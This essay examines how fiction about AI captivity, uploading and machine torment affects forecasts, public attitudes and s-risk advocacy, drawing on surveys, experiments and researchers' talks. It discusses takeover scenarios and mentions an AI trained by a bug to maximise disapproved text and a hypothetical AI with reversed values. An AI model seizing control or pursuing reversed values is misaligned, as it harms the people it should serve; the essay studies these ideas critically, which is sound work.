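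Yudkowsky is right about likelihood, but his advice against using films even as starting points is stricter than his argument requires. Someone who brings up *The Matrix* to ask whether machines would have a use for human bodies can get a clear answer, which is mostly no. Less than two years after giving that advice, Yudkowsky published a story of his own, "Failed Utopia #4-2". It shows how a machine could respect 107 precautions and still do something its maker would hate, though he wasn't predicting that the story's events would happen.

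### The arithmetic of detail

Details make a story more convincing but the events in it less probable. Suppose a scenario has ten details, each 90 per cent likely and independent of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. With twenty such details, it is about 12 per cent. A reader who checks the details one at a time will agree with each, and may not notice that the scenario as a whole is probably wrong. Few predictions about advanced AI deserve even 90 per cent confidence. If each of the ten details is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all are right is about 11 per cent.

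In most stories, however, the details affect one another's probability. A machine that has imprisoned all of humanity very probably also watches people and controls their food, so adding those details makes the scenario only slightly less likely. If the first detail is 90 per cent likely and each of the other nine is 99 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario is 82 per cent likely. Details can also make each other less likely, as in *The Matrix*, where the machines have fusion power but also farm people for energy. Ten details at 90 per cent each could have any joint probability from 0 to 90 per cent, and the figure of 35 per cent applies if they are independent.

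Even if every particular story is improbable, something of the same general kind may be likely. If there were 200 mutually exclusive ways for people to end up living permanently under machines, each with a probability of 0.2 per cent, the chance that one of them would happen would be 40 per cent. So it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole class because of the improbability of a single scenario, such as people being kept in pods with cables in their skulls.

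New plots don't raise the total probability, because they only divide the same possibilities more finely. Estimating that total requires arguing about the whole class of outcomes directly. Greenblatt does this when he asks whether an AI would have any motive to spend a tiny share of its resources on people. His answer is still a guess, but it doesn't depend on story details such as pods or humanoids.

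### What a plot requires

Most plots need survivors, because a story in which everybody dies at the start has nobody left to follow. Čapek's robots spare Alquist and AM spares five people, which lets both stories continue. This need for survivors could greatly affect how often readers see people survive. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 machine takeovers would kill everyone, and that writers are 50 times as likely to choose a takeover that leaves survivors as one that doesn't. About 85 per cent of the stories would then have survivors, although only 10 per cent of takeovers would.

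Fiction therefore probably makes survival look much more common than it would be. That doesn't show survival is unlikely, since there are reasons to expect it that have nothing to do with plots. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in his 1993 symposium paper *Technological Singularity* that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He thought superhuman machines might have jobs for minds of roughly human ability, some as dull as processing signals.

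The captor also needs motives that an audience can follow. Hatred, duty and a shortage of energy all work, but a machine with a goal nobody can relate to gives the other characters little to argue with. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) adds that writers are under pressure to give AI a body, because a robot is easier to picture than an algorithm or a network. It also points to a lack of accountability, since audiences and critics don't usually ask whether a film helped anyone prepare for the future.

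A story usually also needs some chance of escape. Neo wakes up, Nanette's copy finds someone to blackmail, and even Underhill and Sledge fire their beam. This may be the most misleading of the three requirements, because whether life under machines is an existential catastrophe depends on whether it is permanent.

Escape is also easier to write than it would be to carry out, because authors can't make a captor much more intelligent than themselves. Vinge once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, quotes the rejection letter from John W. Campbell, the editor who had published "With Folded Hands". It began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep such characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

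Arbital gives chess as an example. Anyone who could predict every move of the computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by copying it. A weaker player can predict that Deep Blue will win, but not how. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future" for this reason. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that one can often see where an author has added something to keep a story's world intelligible.

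He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. By this standard AM is only weakly superhuman, because it thinks extremely fast but about grievances that a person might have.

*If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), a post on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, calls Campbell's verdict silly, since he had been publishing stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. The objection is partly right, because writers can describe what a superintelligence does to the world, just as Campbell's writers described rockets they couldn't have built. But when a prisoner outwits a superintelligent captor, the result depends on which plans the captor would have foreseen, and the author has only human intelligence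 to work that out. Escapes are therefore the least trustworthy part of these stories. Iceman handles the problem better than most, because Lars doesn't realise that CelestAI has outmanoeuvred him until afterwards.

### Fiction as thought experiment

A story, like a thought experiment, can be useful without being likely. Nozick's argument doesn't depend on whether experience machines exist. In *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai argued that fiction can give people insight even if it can't give them much evidence. People need insight because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know. They overlook some possibilities entirely, and may first encounter them in a story.

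A commenter objected that in a sane world serious analysis would do this job, since it is better to ask directly what could happen than what would be entertaining. That is a good objection where such analysis exists. But in 1947, 67 years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Williamson described a machine that followed its directive too well, and readers then had few other places to find the idea.

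Novelists tend to include the details that philosophers leave out of thought experiments to avoid distracting from the point. Nozick's experience machine is a better test of whether pleasure is all that matters than Cypher's choice in *The Matrix*, because Cypher has to trust Agent Smith. That detail also makes the film a better reminder of what could go wrong if somebody really offered an experience machine. Readers can turn a story into a thought experiment by changing one feature at a time, such as by giving Underhill's town in "With Folded Hands" an exit.

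Avin treats fiction as one way to explore possible futures, alongside surveys, expert studies, data trends and role-play. He sees its strengths as unlimited imagination and openness to almost anyone, and one of its weaknesses as a pull towards extremes. He adds that experts' predictions also tend to turn out badly. He recommends looking at all the stories in circulation together and asking which dominate people's thinking without good reason, and which are missing. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports that its contributing scholars found a lack of stories about the everyday realities of the technology.

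Games can avoid some of the demands of plot. In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), one of Avin's examples, the player plays an AI that turns everything into paperclips, so the game can continue with no human survivors.

### Machines that stand for something else

Many stories about AI may be using it as a metaphor for something else. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) reads Skynet and the machine ruler of the *Matrix* films as metaphors for oppressive systems that nobody can oppose. In the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, an AI called Indra replaces Huxley's human rulers. Hermann is fairly sure that a new film of Kafka's *The Trial*, about a bank clerk whose prosecutors never tell him the charge, would also make the court an AI.

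If Skynet represents a military dictatorship, that would explain why it behaves like a dictator. Nobody has shown that a machine would behave this way, so a reader who wants to learn about machines should set such features aside.

Heffernan (2023) takes a harder line in *Orga is not Mecha*, tracing the idea that AI is an existential risk to fiction and arguing that reading such fiction literally is damaging the world. But an idea can start in fiction and still be true, and neither Soares nor Christiano relies on a film when they argue about how much sunlight an AI would spare.

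The metaphorical and literal readings can also both be right. "Lena" is probably a parable about labour, as its readers say, and qntm is also right that an upload's owner could reset him every morning. On Sparrow's view of freedom, a machine that nobody can overrule wrongs people in much the same way as a government that nobody can overrule.

### Charismatic threats

Skynet is so famous that it may distort people's priorities. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) extend the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to some dangers. Weber used the term for leaders whom people treat as having exceptional or even supernatural powers. Conservation has a similar problem, since people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered.

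Agar and Vilaça distinguish two kinds of reason people might worry more about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a well-made film. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a fungus that infects insects in real life nearly wipes out humanity. The series may have made people worry more about fungi, but it gave them no new evidence. A study that found the fungus infecting mice would be an intrinsic cause. The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so Agar and Vilaça fear that worrying about Skynet takes attention from duller dangers such as climate change.

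Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that they don't estimate how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is. They can therefore show that a film is a bad reason to worry, but not that people worry too much, because that depends on how great the danger is. A bad reason can even move people closer to the right level of concern. They accept that this may have happened with *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film in which climate change suddenly brings on an ice age.

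Agar and his coauthors write about extinction, but a scenario's charisma could also distort comparisons between outcomes with survivors. AM is far more charismatic than a warehouse full of delivery programs that might be in pain. They propose "imagination insurance", which means asking a much wider range of people to imagine how things could go wrong before anybody works out the odds. Agar was impressed by a visit to Tonga in 2019, where people thought about the future in ways that were new to him. Collecting more stories is a sensible way to offset a few overfamous ones, as long as nobody mistakes the longer list for a forecast.

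### The six patterns without their plots

Each of the six patterns contains an idea worth keeping even if nothing like the story ever happens, as well as features included mainly because the writer needed them.

| Pattern | Idea worth keeping | Feature that comes from storytelling |
|---|---|---|
| Protective captivity | A machine that protects one good thing may sacrifice all the others, and people may be unable to correct it | An inventor who is on hand to explain his mistake and try to undo it |
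| Servitude | Being useful protects people only until the machine finds a better substitute | A need for human bodies that lasts for centuries, so that there is always someone to rebel |
| Simulated world | People can be deceived, isolated or confined even if the objects around them are real | A glitch or a stranger that reveals the truth, and a body to wake up in |
| Upload | Whoever runs the computer can copy, reset or speed up a mind, with nobody outside knowing | A captor with a personal grudge, and prisoners clever enough to beat him |
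| Alteration | Contentment is no evidence of a good life if a machine can produce it directly | Someone who stays unaltered long enough to notice what the others have lost |
| Torment | Terrible suffering could be a side effect of some other goal, or the result of a threat | A machine that hates people, and a handful of victims whom readers can get to know |

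## What the stories do to public thinking

A story may be poor evidence about the future and still change how people think about it. It can give them something to picture, change what they expect to happen, or change which technologies they want. It can have one of these effects without the others. Someone who has seen *The Matrix* can picture a field of people in pods, be sure it will never exist, and still want a computer connected to her brain.

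### A gap in what people can picture

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) report on interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest. They interviewed 30 before ChatGPT came out, between October 2021 and April 2022, and the other 30 afterward, between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old, none was taking a degree in science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future involving AI and robots, whether or not either was likely. They asked separately what the student really expected.

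The students found it easy to imagine bad futures. One man described people fleeing through flames in a civil war against robots, followed by a robot dictatorship in which people lived on in smaller civilisations. He thought he had got this from a film but couldn't name it. A woman who was asked for a distant bad future answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title in this way, trusting the interviewer to fill in the rest. Another student brought up the idle passengers in *WALL-E* to explain how bad it would be if machines did everything and nobody felt useful. These students were thinking about more than extinction, since people survive in both the robot dictatorship and *WALL-E*.

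The students' good futures were much less developed than their bad ones, which often involved a complete change in how people live. The good ones resembled the present with some improvements. Students hoped for better healthcare and schools, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes. One imagined something like today's robot vacuum cleaners, but for the whole house. Across all 60 interviews, the only films that came up as positive examples were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. *Elysium* is an odd choice, because most of the people in it live in misery on a ruined Earth.

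Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the good one was easier because they hoped for it, and the researchers suspect this was partly wishful thinking.

Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't describe a good future will find it hard to work towards one. One student similarly said that without positive utopias people would keep adapting to whatever technology came along. The researchers recommend an exercise called backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This seems sensible, although the interviews don't show that the lack of a positive vision has stopped anyone from acting.

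They also don't show that films caused it. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If most people are influenced in this way, researchers will struggle to find an unaffected group for comparison.

Bad futures may simply be easier to describe, whatever the subject. More happens in a disaster than in a contented life, and readers have generally preferred Dante's *Inferno* to his *Paradiso*. Interviewers could check this by asking the same students to describe a good and a bad future for medicine, or for their home town. If the gap were as wide there, films about AI would probably explain little of it.

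### From picturing to expecting

Most of the students did not expect the vivid futures they had described. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The usual view was that films exaggerate real problems. One student said the films all contain "a little bit of truth" but are "terribly amplified". Students therefore expected milder versions of the problems in the films, and thought the extreme versions were 100 or 200 years away.

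The students were more careful than good-story bias would suggest, since they knew that film-makers need conflict and allowed for it. But a person who tones down a film is still using it as a starting point. Toning down *The Terminator* produces a smaller conflict with robots, not a future that no film has shown. Yudkowsky's complaint about using films as starting points applies better here than to someone who uses a film to ask a question.

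Some people may also overcorrect for what they see in films. A few students found the films so negative that they ended up thinking better of AI. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect, and add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot.

In the second round of interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own use of ChatGPT and similar programs. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new programs showed how exaggerated the films were, while others thought a fluent chatbot made the films more believable. The two rounds involved different students, and much else happened in those three years, so ChatGPT may not explain all of the change.

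Surveys of larger groups have produced less dramatic results. Cave and colleagues, who sorted stories about AI into four hopes and four fears, asked 1,078 British adults about all eight in a survey published in 2019. The percentages for concern and likelihood count only people who chose one of the three most extreme points on a ten-point scale.

| What respondents read about | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
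|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for people | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality: AI revolutionises medicine so that we could live for ever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
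| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The 30 per cent who thought an uprising likely were asked only about computers that might become more powerful than people, not about what the computers would do next. They were not necessarily predicting a war or a massacre, since the description fits Williamson's humanoids, AM and Banks's kindly Minds equally well. None of the eight describes machines farming, copying or torturing people. "Inhumanity" is the closest to alteration, and only 13 per cent had heard of it, even though the Borg had been on television for three decades.

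The survey also asked people to describe AI in their own words. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. That is a much smaller share than the 50 out of 60 students, though an interview lasting half an hour or more gives people many more chances to mention a film.

A year later, in March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults a similar question. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*. Thirteen per cent mentioned technology getting out of control or doing serious harm, but only 56 people, about 3 per cent, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world.

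People who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to mention dangers. People who mentioned fiction were no more opposed to AI than those who didn't. A film can evidently be the first thing someone thinks of without determining their opinion of AI.

Readers may also keep fantastic stories somewhat separate from what they believe. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues describe experiments in which people read stories containing information and later answered questions about the real world. Participants relied on information from a fantastic story, but less than on information from an ordinary one.

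### Who approves of uploading?

Much of the research on whether fiction changes people's opinions starts from cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. According to this theory, people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Later researchers have applied it to single genres, such as crime dramas or science fiction. They often combine it with narrative transportation, which means becoming so absorbed in a story that one stops noticing one's surroundings. Absorbed viewers may object less to the story's assumptions.

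Surveys have found that science-fiction fans like the idea of uploading more than other people do, even though they have spent years watching stories in which copied people suffer.

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his own brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy the work of each to a computer. When they finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants then judged his actions, for instance whether they were morally correct or whether he should be punished.

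In every study, people who were more interested in science fiction approved more of uploading. People who cared more about moral purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, approved less. There was some evidence that people who feared death more also approved more, which suggests that they saw uploading as a way to go on living.

In the last study, with 303 Finnish students, each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest in science fiction was associated with about a fifth of a point more approval. Purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together accounted for only about 9 per cent of the differences in approval.

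In one study, researchers varied whether the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and detected no difference. Each group had only about 40 people, however, so the study could have missed a moderate preference for the android over the chimpanzee.

A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 found the same connection without using a story. Respondents rated their support for developing technology to upload human minds to a computer, from 0 (most opposed) to 4 (most supportive). The average was 1.72, or slightly opposed. Support rose by about 0.31 for each point on a four-point scale of how often people watched science fiction. If the relationship is linear, people who hardly ever watch it would average about 1.3, and those who watch it nearly every day would average about 2.25, which is only mildly in favour.

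People who watched more science fiction were keener on uploading, but not clearly more likely overall to think it would happen. This is almost the reverse of good-story bias. People who said they became deeply absorbed in science fiction were slightly more likely to expect uploading, but no more likely to support it.

Following news about science and technology also predicted both, and more strongly than science fiction did. People who worry about the influence of films might therefore consider news coverage too, since readers have more reason to believe a news story than an episode of *Black Mirror*. News organisations have published hopeful claims about uploading from Elon Musk and a researcher on the fly brain.

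Both studies measured viewing and approval at about the same time, so they can't show which came first. Brewer and colleagues addressed this problem by questioning 1,205 of their original respondents again in September and October 2020, but they asked about AI in general, not uploading. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether someone's support for AI would rise or fall over the six months between surveys.

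Watching science fiction did seem to matter among people who also followed technology news closely. Those who often watched it had predicted support of 2.89 out of 4, compared with 2.30 for those who never did. Among people who hardly followed technology news, the figures were nearly the same, at 2.40 and 2.33. News coverage at the time was mostly favourable to AI, and the researchers suggest that it may have brought to mind science fiction's helpful robots instead of its murderous ones.

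By contrast, among keen viewers of science fiction, talking more about technology with friends and family went with less support for AI. Perhaps people talk more about the menacing films. But these patterns are subtle, and adding all the combinations to the analysis explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences between people.

### Why frightening stories might go with approval

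The simplest explanation for the uploading results is that people who enjoy new technology probably watch more science fiction and approve of uploading, even if no film ever changed their minds. The 2024 survey controlled for age, sex, income, education, politics, religion and interest in science news, which removes part of this problem, but it did not directly measure how much people liked new technology.

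Familiarity might also play a part. The idea of a mind leaving its body is strange, and disgusting to some people, but perhaps less so after they have seen it many times. Laakasuo and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and the link with disgust fits it. That link would fit equally well if people who are hard to disgust were drawn to science fiction in the first place.

A frightening story also has to show the technology working. In "White Christmas", Matt can be cruel to Greta's copy only because it is complete enough to be bored and lonely. A viewer could be horrified by Matt but convinced that uploading would be marvellous if the law kept people like him away from it. David Kirby, who studies how films portray science, has argued that even frightening films can excite the public about a technology by showing that it could exist.

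The questions in these studies also leave out nearly everything that makes the stories frightening. The scientist in the Finnish and American studies chooses to upload himself and wakes up unharmed. He is much more like Yorkie in "San Junipero" than Joe Potter. The 2024 survey asked about developing the technology without mentioning who would own the computers. A devoted viewer of *Black Mirror* could strongly support uploading and also want Matt sent to prison, and neither study would have recorded the second opinion.

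A single scale also records mixed feelings badly. Someone who finds uploading both thrilling and appalling may choose the midpoint between opposition and support, and so may someone who has never thought about it. *Robocalypse?*, a paper on attitudes to autonomous robots, argues that films contribute to mixed feelings about these robots by showing them as both highly capable and dangerously unpredictable.

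The surveys also count all science fiction together, so a person who watches *Star Trek* every night receives the same score as one who watches films about killer computers every night. The results show only that people who watch more science fiction of any kind approve more, not that frightening portrayals increase approval.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to watch "White Christmas", "San Junipero" or something unrelated. A few weeks later, they would ask everyone about uploading and the rights of copied minds. If "White Christmas" made people want stronger rights for copies without making them oppose uploading, it would have worked fairly well as a warning.

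### Experiments with robots on film

Several experiments have studied fictional robots, mostly friendly ones. Appel and his coauthors randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who investigate a man building a time machine. Both groups answered questions straight afterwards and again two weeks later.

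Students who had watched *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what a humanoid robot was. Those with a clearer idea felt closer to such robots, and those who felt closer were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there after two weeks. The researchers controlled only which film people saw, so they can be fairly confident that the film made the idea clearer, but the later steps are correlations. A student who already wanted a robot might have felt closer to robots for that reason. The study is also weak evidence about the general public, because it had only 56 participants and their average age was 21.

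The researchers think fiction can give meaning to technologies that would otherwise be unsettling, because people understand a robot's role once they have seen one in a story. Appel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people found a robot less eerie after reading a short story about it than after reading an information leaflet. Such an effect could be useful or dangerous, depending on whether the robot deserves trust. Williamson's humanoids arrive as helpful household servants, and the townspeople might have signed up even sooner if they had seen films like *Robot & Frank*.

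Brewer and his colleagues describe another experiment that combined pictures with written arguments about AI. Some people saw menacing machines from fiction, such as Skynet or the villain Ultron from the *Avengers* films, and others saw harmless helper robots. Support was highest among those who saw helpers and read about AI as a tool of progress, and lowest among those who saw villains and read about its dangers. The researchers suggest that the pictures and words reinforced each other. Because these two groups differed in both what they saw and what they read, comparing them does not show how much a picture of Skynet would affect support by itself.

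How people feel about a particular robot character may matter more than how many films they have seen. *Optimus Primed*, a study of how film robots shape people's ideas of real ones, cites earlier work by Sundar and colleagues. They found that people who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots, particularly if the characters were humanlike and had aroused their sympathy. This is another correlation, but feeling sympathy for a film robot could plausibly make people less anxious about other robots.

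The clearest result in the opposite direction concerns weapons. In 2018 Young and Carpenter published a survey experiment on "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They asked in their title whether science fiction affects political fact, and answered "Yes and No". People who watched more science fiction had more reservations about these weapons. But the experiment didn't control how much science fiction people had already watched, so the link between their viewing and their opinions is open to the same doubts as in an ordinary survey.

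These results are consistent if people apply a film mainly to machines that resemble the one in it. *The Terminator* bears directly on autonomous weapons because its machines hunt people, and Frank's robot bears on care robots because it cooks and reminds him to eat well. It is less clear which film people would think of if a company offered to store their minds or a government proposed letting an AI take over public safety.

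### Blaming the films

*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026) is a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025. Pintér concludes that fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for AI and robots, but that its effect on people is complex and depends heavily on context. Pintér also helped conduct the Budapest interviews, whose results are consistent with this conclusion.

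The review separates what researchers have measured from what they have only supposed. Paul Burgess, for example, suggested in 2022 that fears drawn from dystopian fiction might change how people think about the rule of law. Pintér notes that no data support this presumed effect. Luke Goode argued in 2018 that the eeriness or grandeur of machines often shapes people's attitudes more than technical knowledge does. His claim is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing people's emotional reactions with their scores on a technical quiz.

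Pintér also discusses the work of the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers about public fears of technology and studied documents and press coverage. She concluded in 2010 that they often used science fiction as an alibi. If people were worried about a new technology, experts could say that they had watched too many films, and so avoid addressing the worry itself. The same experts readily believed that science fiction inspired scientists, yet they assumed that it misled the public, although nobody had shown that the public believed what it saw.

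Kitzinger's point applies well to the British survey, since people can worry about losing a job or a friend without having seen a film. The two most common fears, at 51 per cent each, were that machines would replace the need for human beings and that people would come to prefer AI's company.

### Suffering machines and captive people

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 people in the United States, as Travis M. reports in *Study Report*. They rated their concern about each of 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Misinformation worried people most, followed by scams and by governments using AI to control their citizens. Handing more and more control to AI came seventh and superintelligence thirteenth.

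The suffering of AI systems came last by a wide margin and was the only problem for which the average answer fell below "somewhat concerned". Travis M. suggests that people may think AI systems can't suffer, or may not care even if they can.

This question was about machines that might suffer while people used them, not people whom machines might torment, so the answers don't show how the public would regard Ted in Ellison's story. Uploads don't fit clearly into either group. People might put Acevedo's copies with the suffering AIs if they think of them as software, but would probably be much more concerned if they think of them as Acevedo.

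About half the participants read a longer description of each problem, with examples, and the rest read only a sentence. The longer versions made almost no difference. A novel or a film might still make one, because it has characters and people become absorbed in it, which doesn't happen with a few paragraphs of explanation.

None of these studies tests how people compare extinction with survival under machines. The experiments on Nozick's experience machine come fairly close, but they concern a pleasant simulation that people may refuse. In related studies published in 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead was worse than the step from 80 per cent dead to extinction. When the researchers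 told them that the survivors would build an extremely good future, most thought the second step was worse.

How bad people think extinction would be therefore depends a good deal on what they think it would prevent. A researcher could repeat the study with the survivors living under the humanoids, in Equestria or in AM's tunnels. The imagination gap would make the answers harder to interpret, because people who can picture captivity in detail but a good future only vaguely might be too quick to judge extinction better than survival.

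## How researchers and developers have used these stories

Anyone who wants to warn the public about s-risks has to describe something that hardly anybody has pictured. In 2017, Daniel spoke in Boston at a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He began with the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", showing stills and explaining how Matt forces Greta's copy to work.

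### One episode, many scenarios

In the recorded talk, Daniel immediately calls this scenario "quite unlikely". In the written version, he says it is "virtually certain" not to happen, because the future won't exactly match anything people imagine now. He wanted his audience to worry about a broad range of scenarios that resemble the episode in important ways or are worse.

The episode was useful to him in some ways. It takes a minute to explain, and people don't need a theory of consciousness to see that six months alone in an empty room would be dreadful. It also introduces the two ideas he most needed, that a mind in a computer might suffer and that the person responsible might just be doing his job.

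But a story about one prisoner conveys only how badly she suffers. To picture an s-risk, Daniel's audience had to imagine vastly more prisoners, a number people find hard to grasp. He also warned them against assuming that the worst risk is the one most worth working on. That choice depends on how likely a risk is, how easily anyone could reduce it and how many people are already trying, and the story of Greta's copy doesn't show any of these.

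The example may also have narrowed what people pictured. Several audience members asked what an s-risk might look like without AI or uploaded brains. Daniel suggested a future in which many groups profit from a new technology without caring what it does to others, much as the meat industry treats animals now. Someone else asked why a superintelligence would run minds that suffer. He replied that developers already train programs with signals that indicate how well they are doing, and that later programs trained this way might be able to feel something. Both answers are closer to his main argument than "White Christmas" is, but no famous television episode illustrates them.

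Daniel worried that the subject might seem too weird to attract money and support. Roko's basilisk, the best-known idea about machines torturing people, probably made this worse. He took encouragement from the history of AI safety. Ten years earlier, he said, people had ridiculed worries about superintelligence or equated them with *The Terminator*, yet by 2017 Bill Gates had endorsed a book that discussed paperclip maximisers and mind crime. This shows that a strange idea can become respectable, but it is only one example, and many strange ideas stay on the fringe because they are wrong.

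Opening with a television drama probably makes the problem of weirdness worse for some listeners and better for others. Daniel pointed out that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so they tend to underestimate things that have never happened. "White Christmas" could correct that error by supplying an example, or it could replace the error with good-story bias.

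### Factory farms in place of films

Other introductions to s-risks start from history. Baumann (2017), which names no novel or film, describes how industry made people richer and also let them raise and kill animals in enormous numbers, often in terrible conditions. He concludes that technology and indifference together are enough to cause a moral catastrophe, and that people might treat artificial minds the same way.

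This is better evidence than a story because it happened. According to the notes on an interview with Sentientism, a site about concern for all beings that can suffer, Baumann made the same point and asked why it is "so crazy" to expect something similar on a larger scale. He calls his own examples of what might happen in the future "merely informed speculation" and says that medieval knights could not have conceived of the atomic bomb.

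Baumann also admits that s-risks are neglected partly because abstract arguments about the far future don't move people, a problem that a story would help with. Perhaps this is why the page advertising his book *Avoiding the Worst* takes a different approach from his essay. It opens with *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Black Mirror*, followed by the question of what would happen if such worst cases became real and a promise to concentrate on risks that are "realistic and avoidable". The fiction gets readers' attention, and the promise reassures those it has put off. Yet when Baumann announced the book in October 2022, he said he had written it mainly for effective altruists who already cared about the long-term future, and they presumably needed less persuading than most.

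Neither *Nineteen Eighty-Four* nor *Brave New World* is a good example of an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. George Orwell's dictatorship is cruel but confined to Earth. Rozas (2023) distinguishes dystopias from s-risks for a similar reason in the book review *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, citing *Brave New World*. Readers who know the subject through famous dystopias may therefore expect Baumann's book to be about bad governments.

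The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide also bases its case on real events. Farmers killed about 10 billion land animals a year for meat in 1970, and about 70 billion by 2020. Slaveholders caused vast suffering mostly because they wanted labour and didn't care about the people who supplied it. The guide gives small precedents even for its stranger possibilities. One such possibility is a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI human values but make an error that reverses them. An AI indifferent to people would have no particular reason to hurt them, but one whose concern about suffering was reversed would try to cause more of it. OpenAI once had a harmless accident of this kind. Its researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but because of a bug they trained it to write as much of that text as possible.

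That anecdote serves some of the purposes for which Daniel used "White Christmas". It is short and easy to remember, and nobody can dismiss it as something a scriptwriter made up. But it is also much less upsetting, so it may not persuade anyone to change careers.

Liu and Writer (a pseudonym) wrote the script for a Rational Animations YouTube video about s-risks. They concede that any example "can sound like science fiction", but say nuclear war once did too. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs destroying hundreds of cities in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*.

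In *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells got the details of atomic bombs wrong, since his go on exploding for days, but he was right that people would learn to release the energy in atoms and use it against cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, thought of a nuclear chain reaction the following year, and later tried to keep the idea secret because he could see how it might be used. But Wells also wrote about invading Martians and a time machine, so a list of the predictions that came true can't show how often science fiction is right.

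The video's scenarios include tyrants who rule whole galaxies, factory farms on countless planets, and a program that runs on billions of computers, is accidentally in agony and cannot tell anyone. Liu and Writer argue, as Baumann does, that s-risks could be worrying as a group even if each scenario is unlikely. They add that even a small risk deserves attention if people can do something about it. People in the United States wear seat belts even though their chance of dying in a car accident is only about 1 in 10,000 a year. But seat belts are cheap and known to work, and nobody can yet say the same of most ways of reducing s-risks.

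One commenter on the script suggested avoiding the "sci-fi" feel altogether by agreeing that factory farming is already an s-risk come true. Others objected that a century of farming has probably caused less suffering than hundreds of millions of years of life in the wild, and that this suffering would be negligible compared with that of digital minds trapped in a hell. The objection is fair under Daniel's original definition. It also means that even people who avoid fiction must at some point ask the audience to imagine something, because no historical case is large enough.

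### Does fiction set the agenda?

Some critics think fiction has done much more to the study of AI risk than supply examples for talks. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that generations of engineers took their ambitions from writers such as Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, which made certain ideas attractive whether or not they were sound. He accepts that stories about AI can serve as metaphors or thought experiments, but denies that they can help anyone foresee or assess a technology, because their authors wrote them to entertain.

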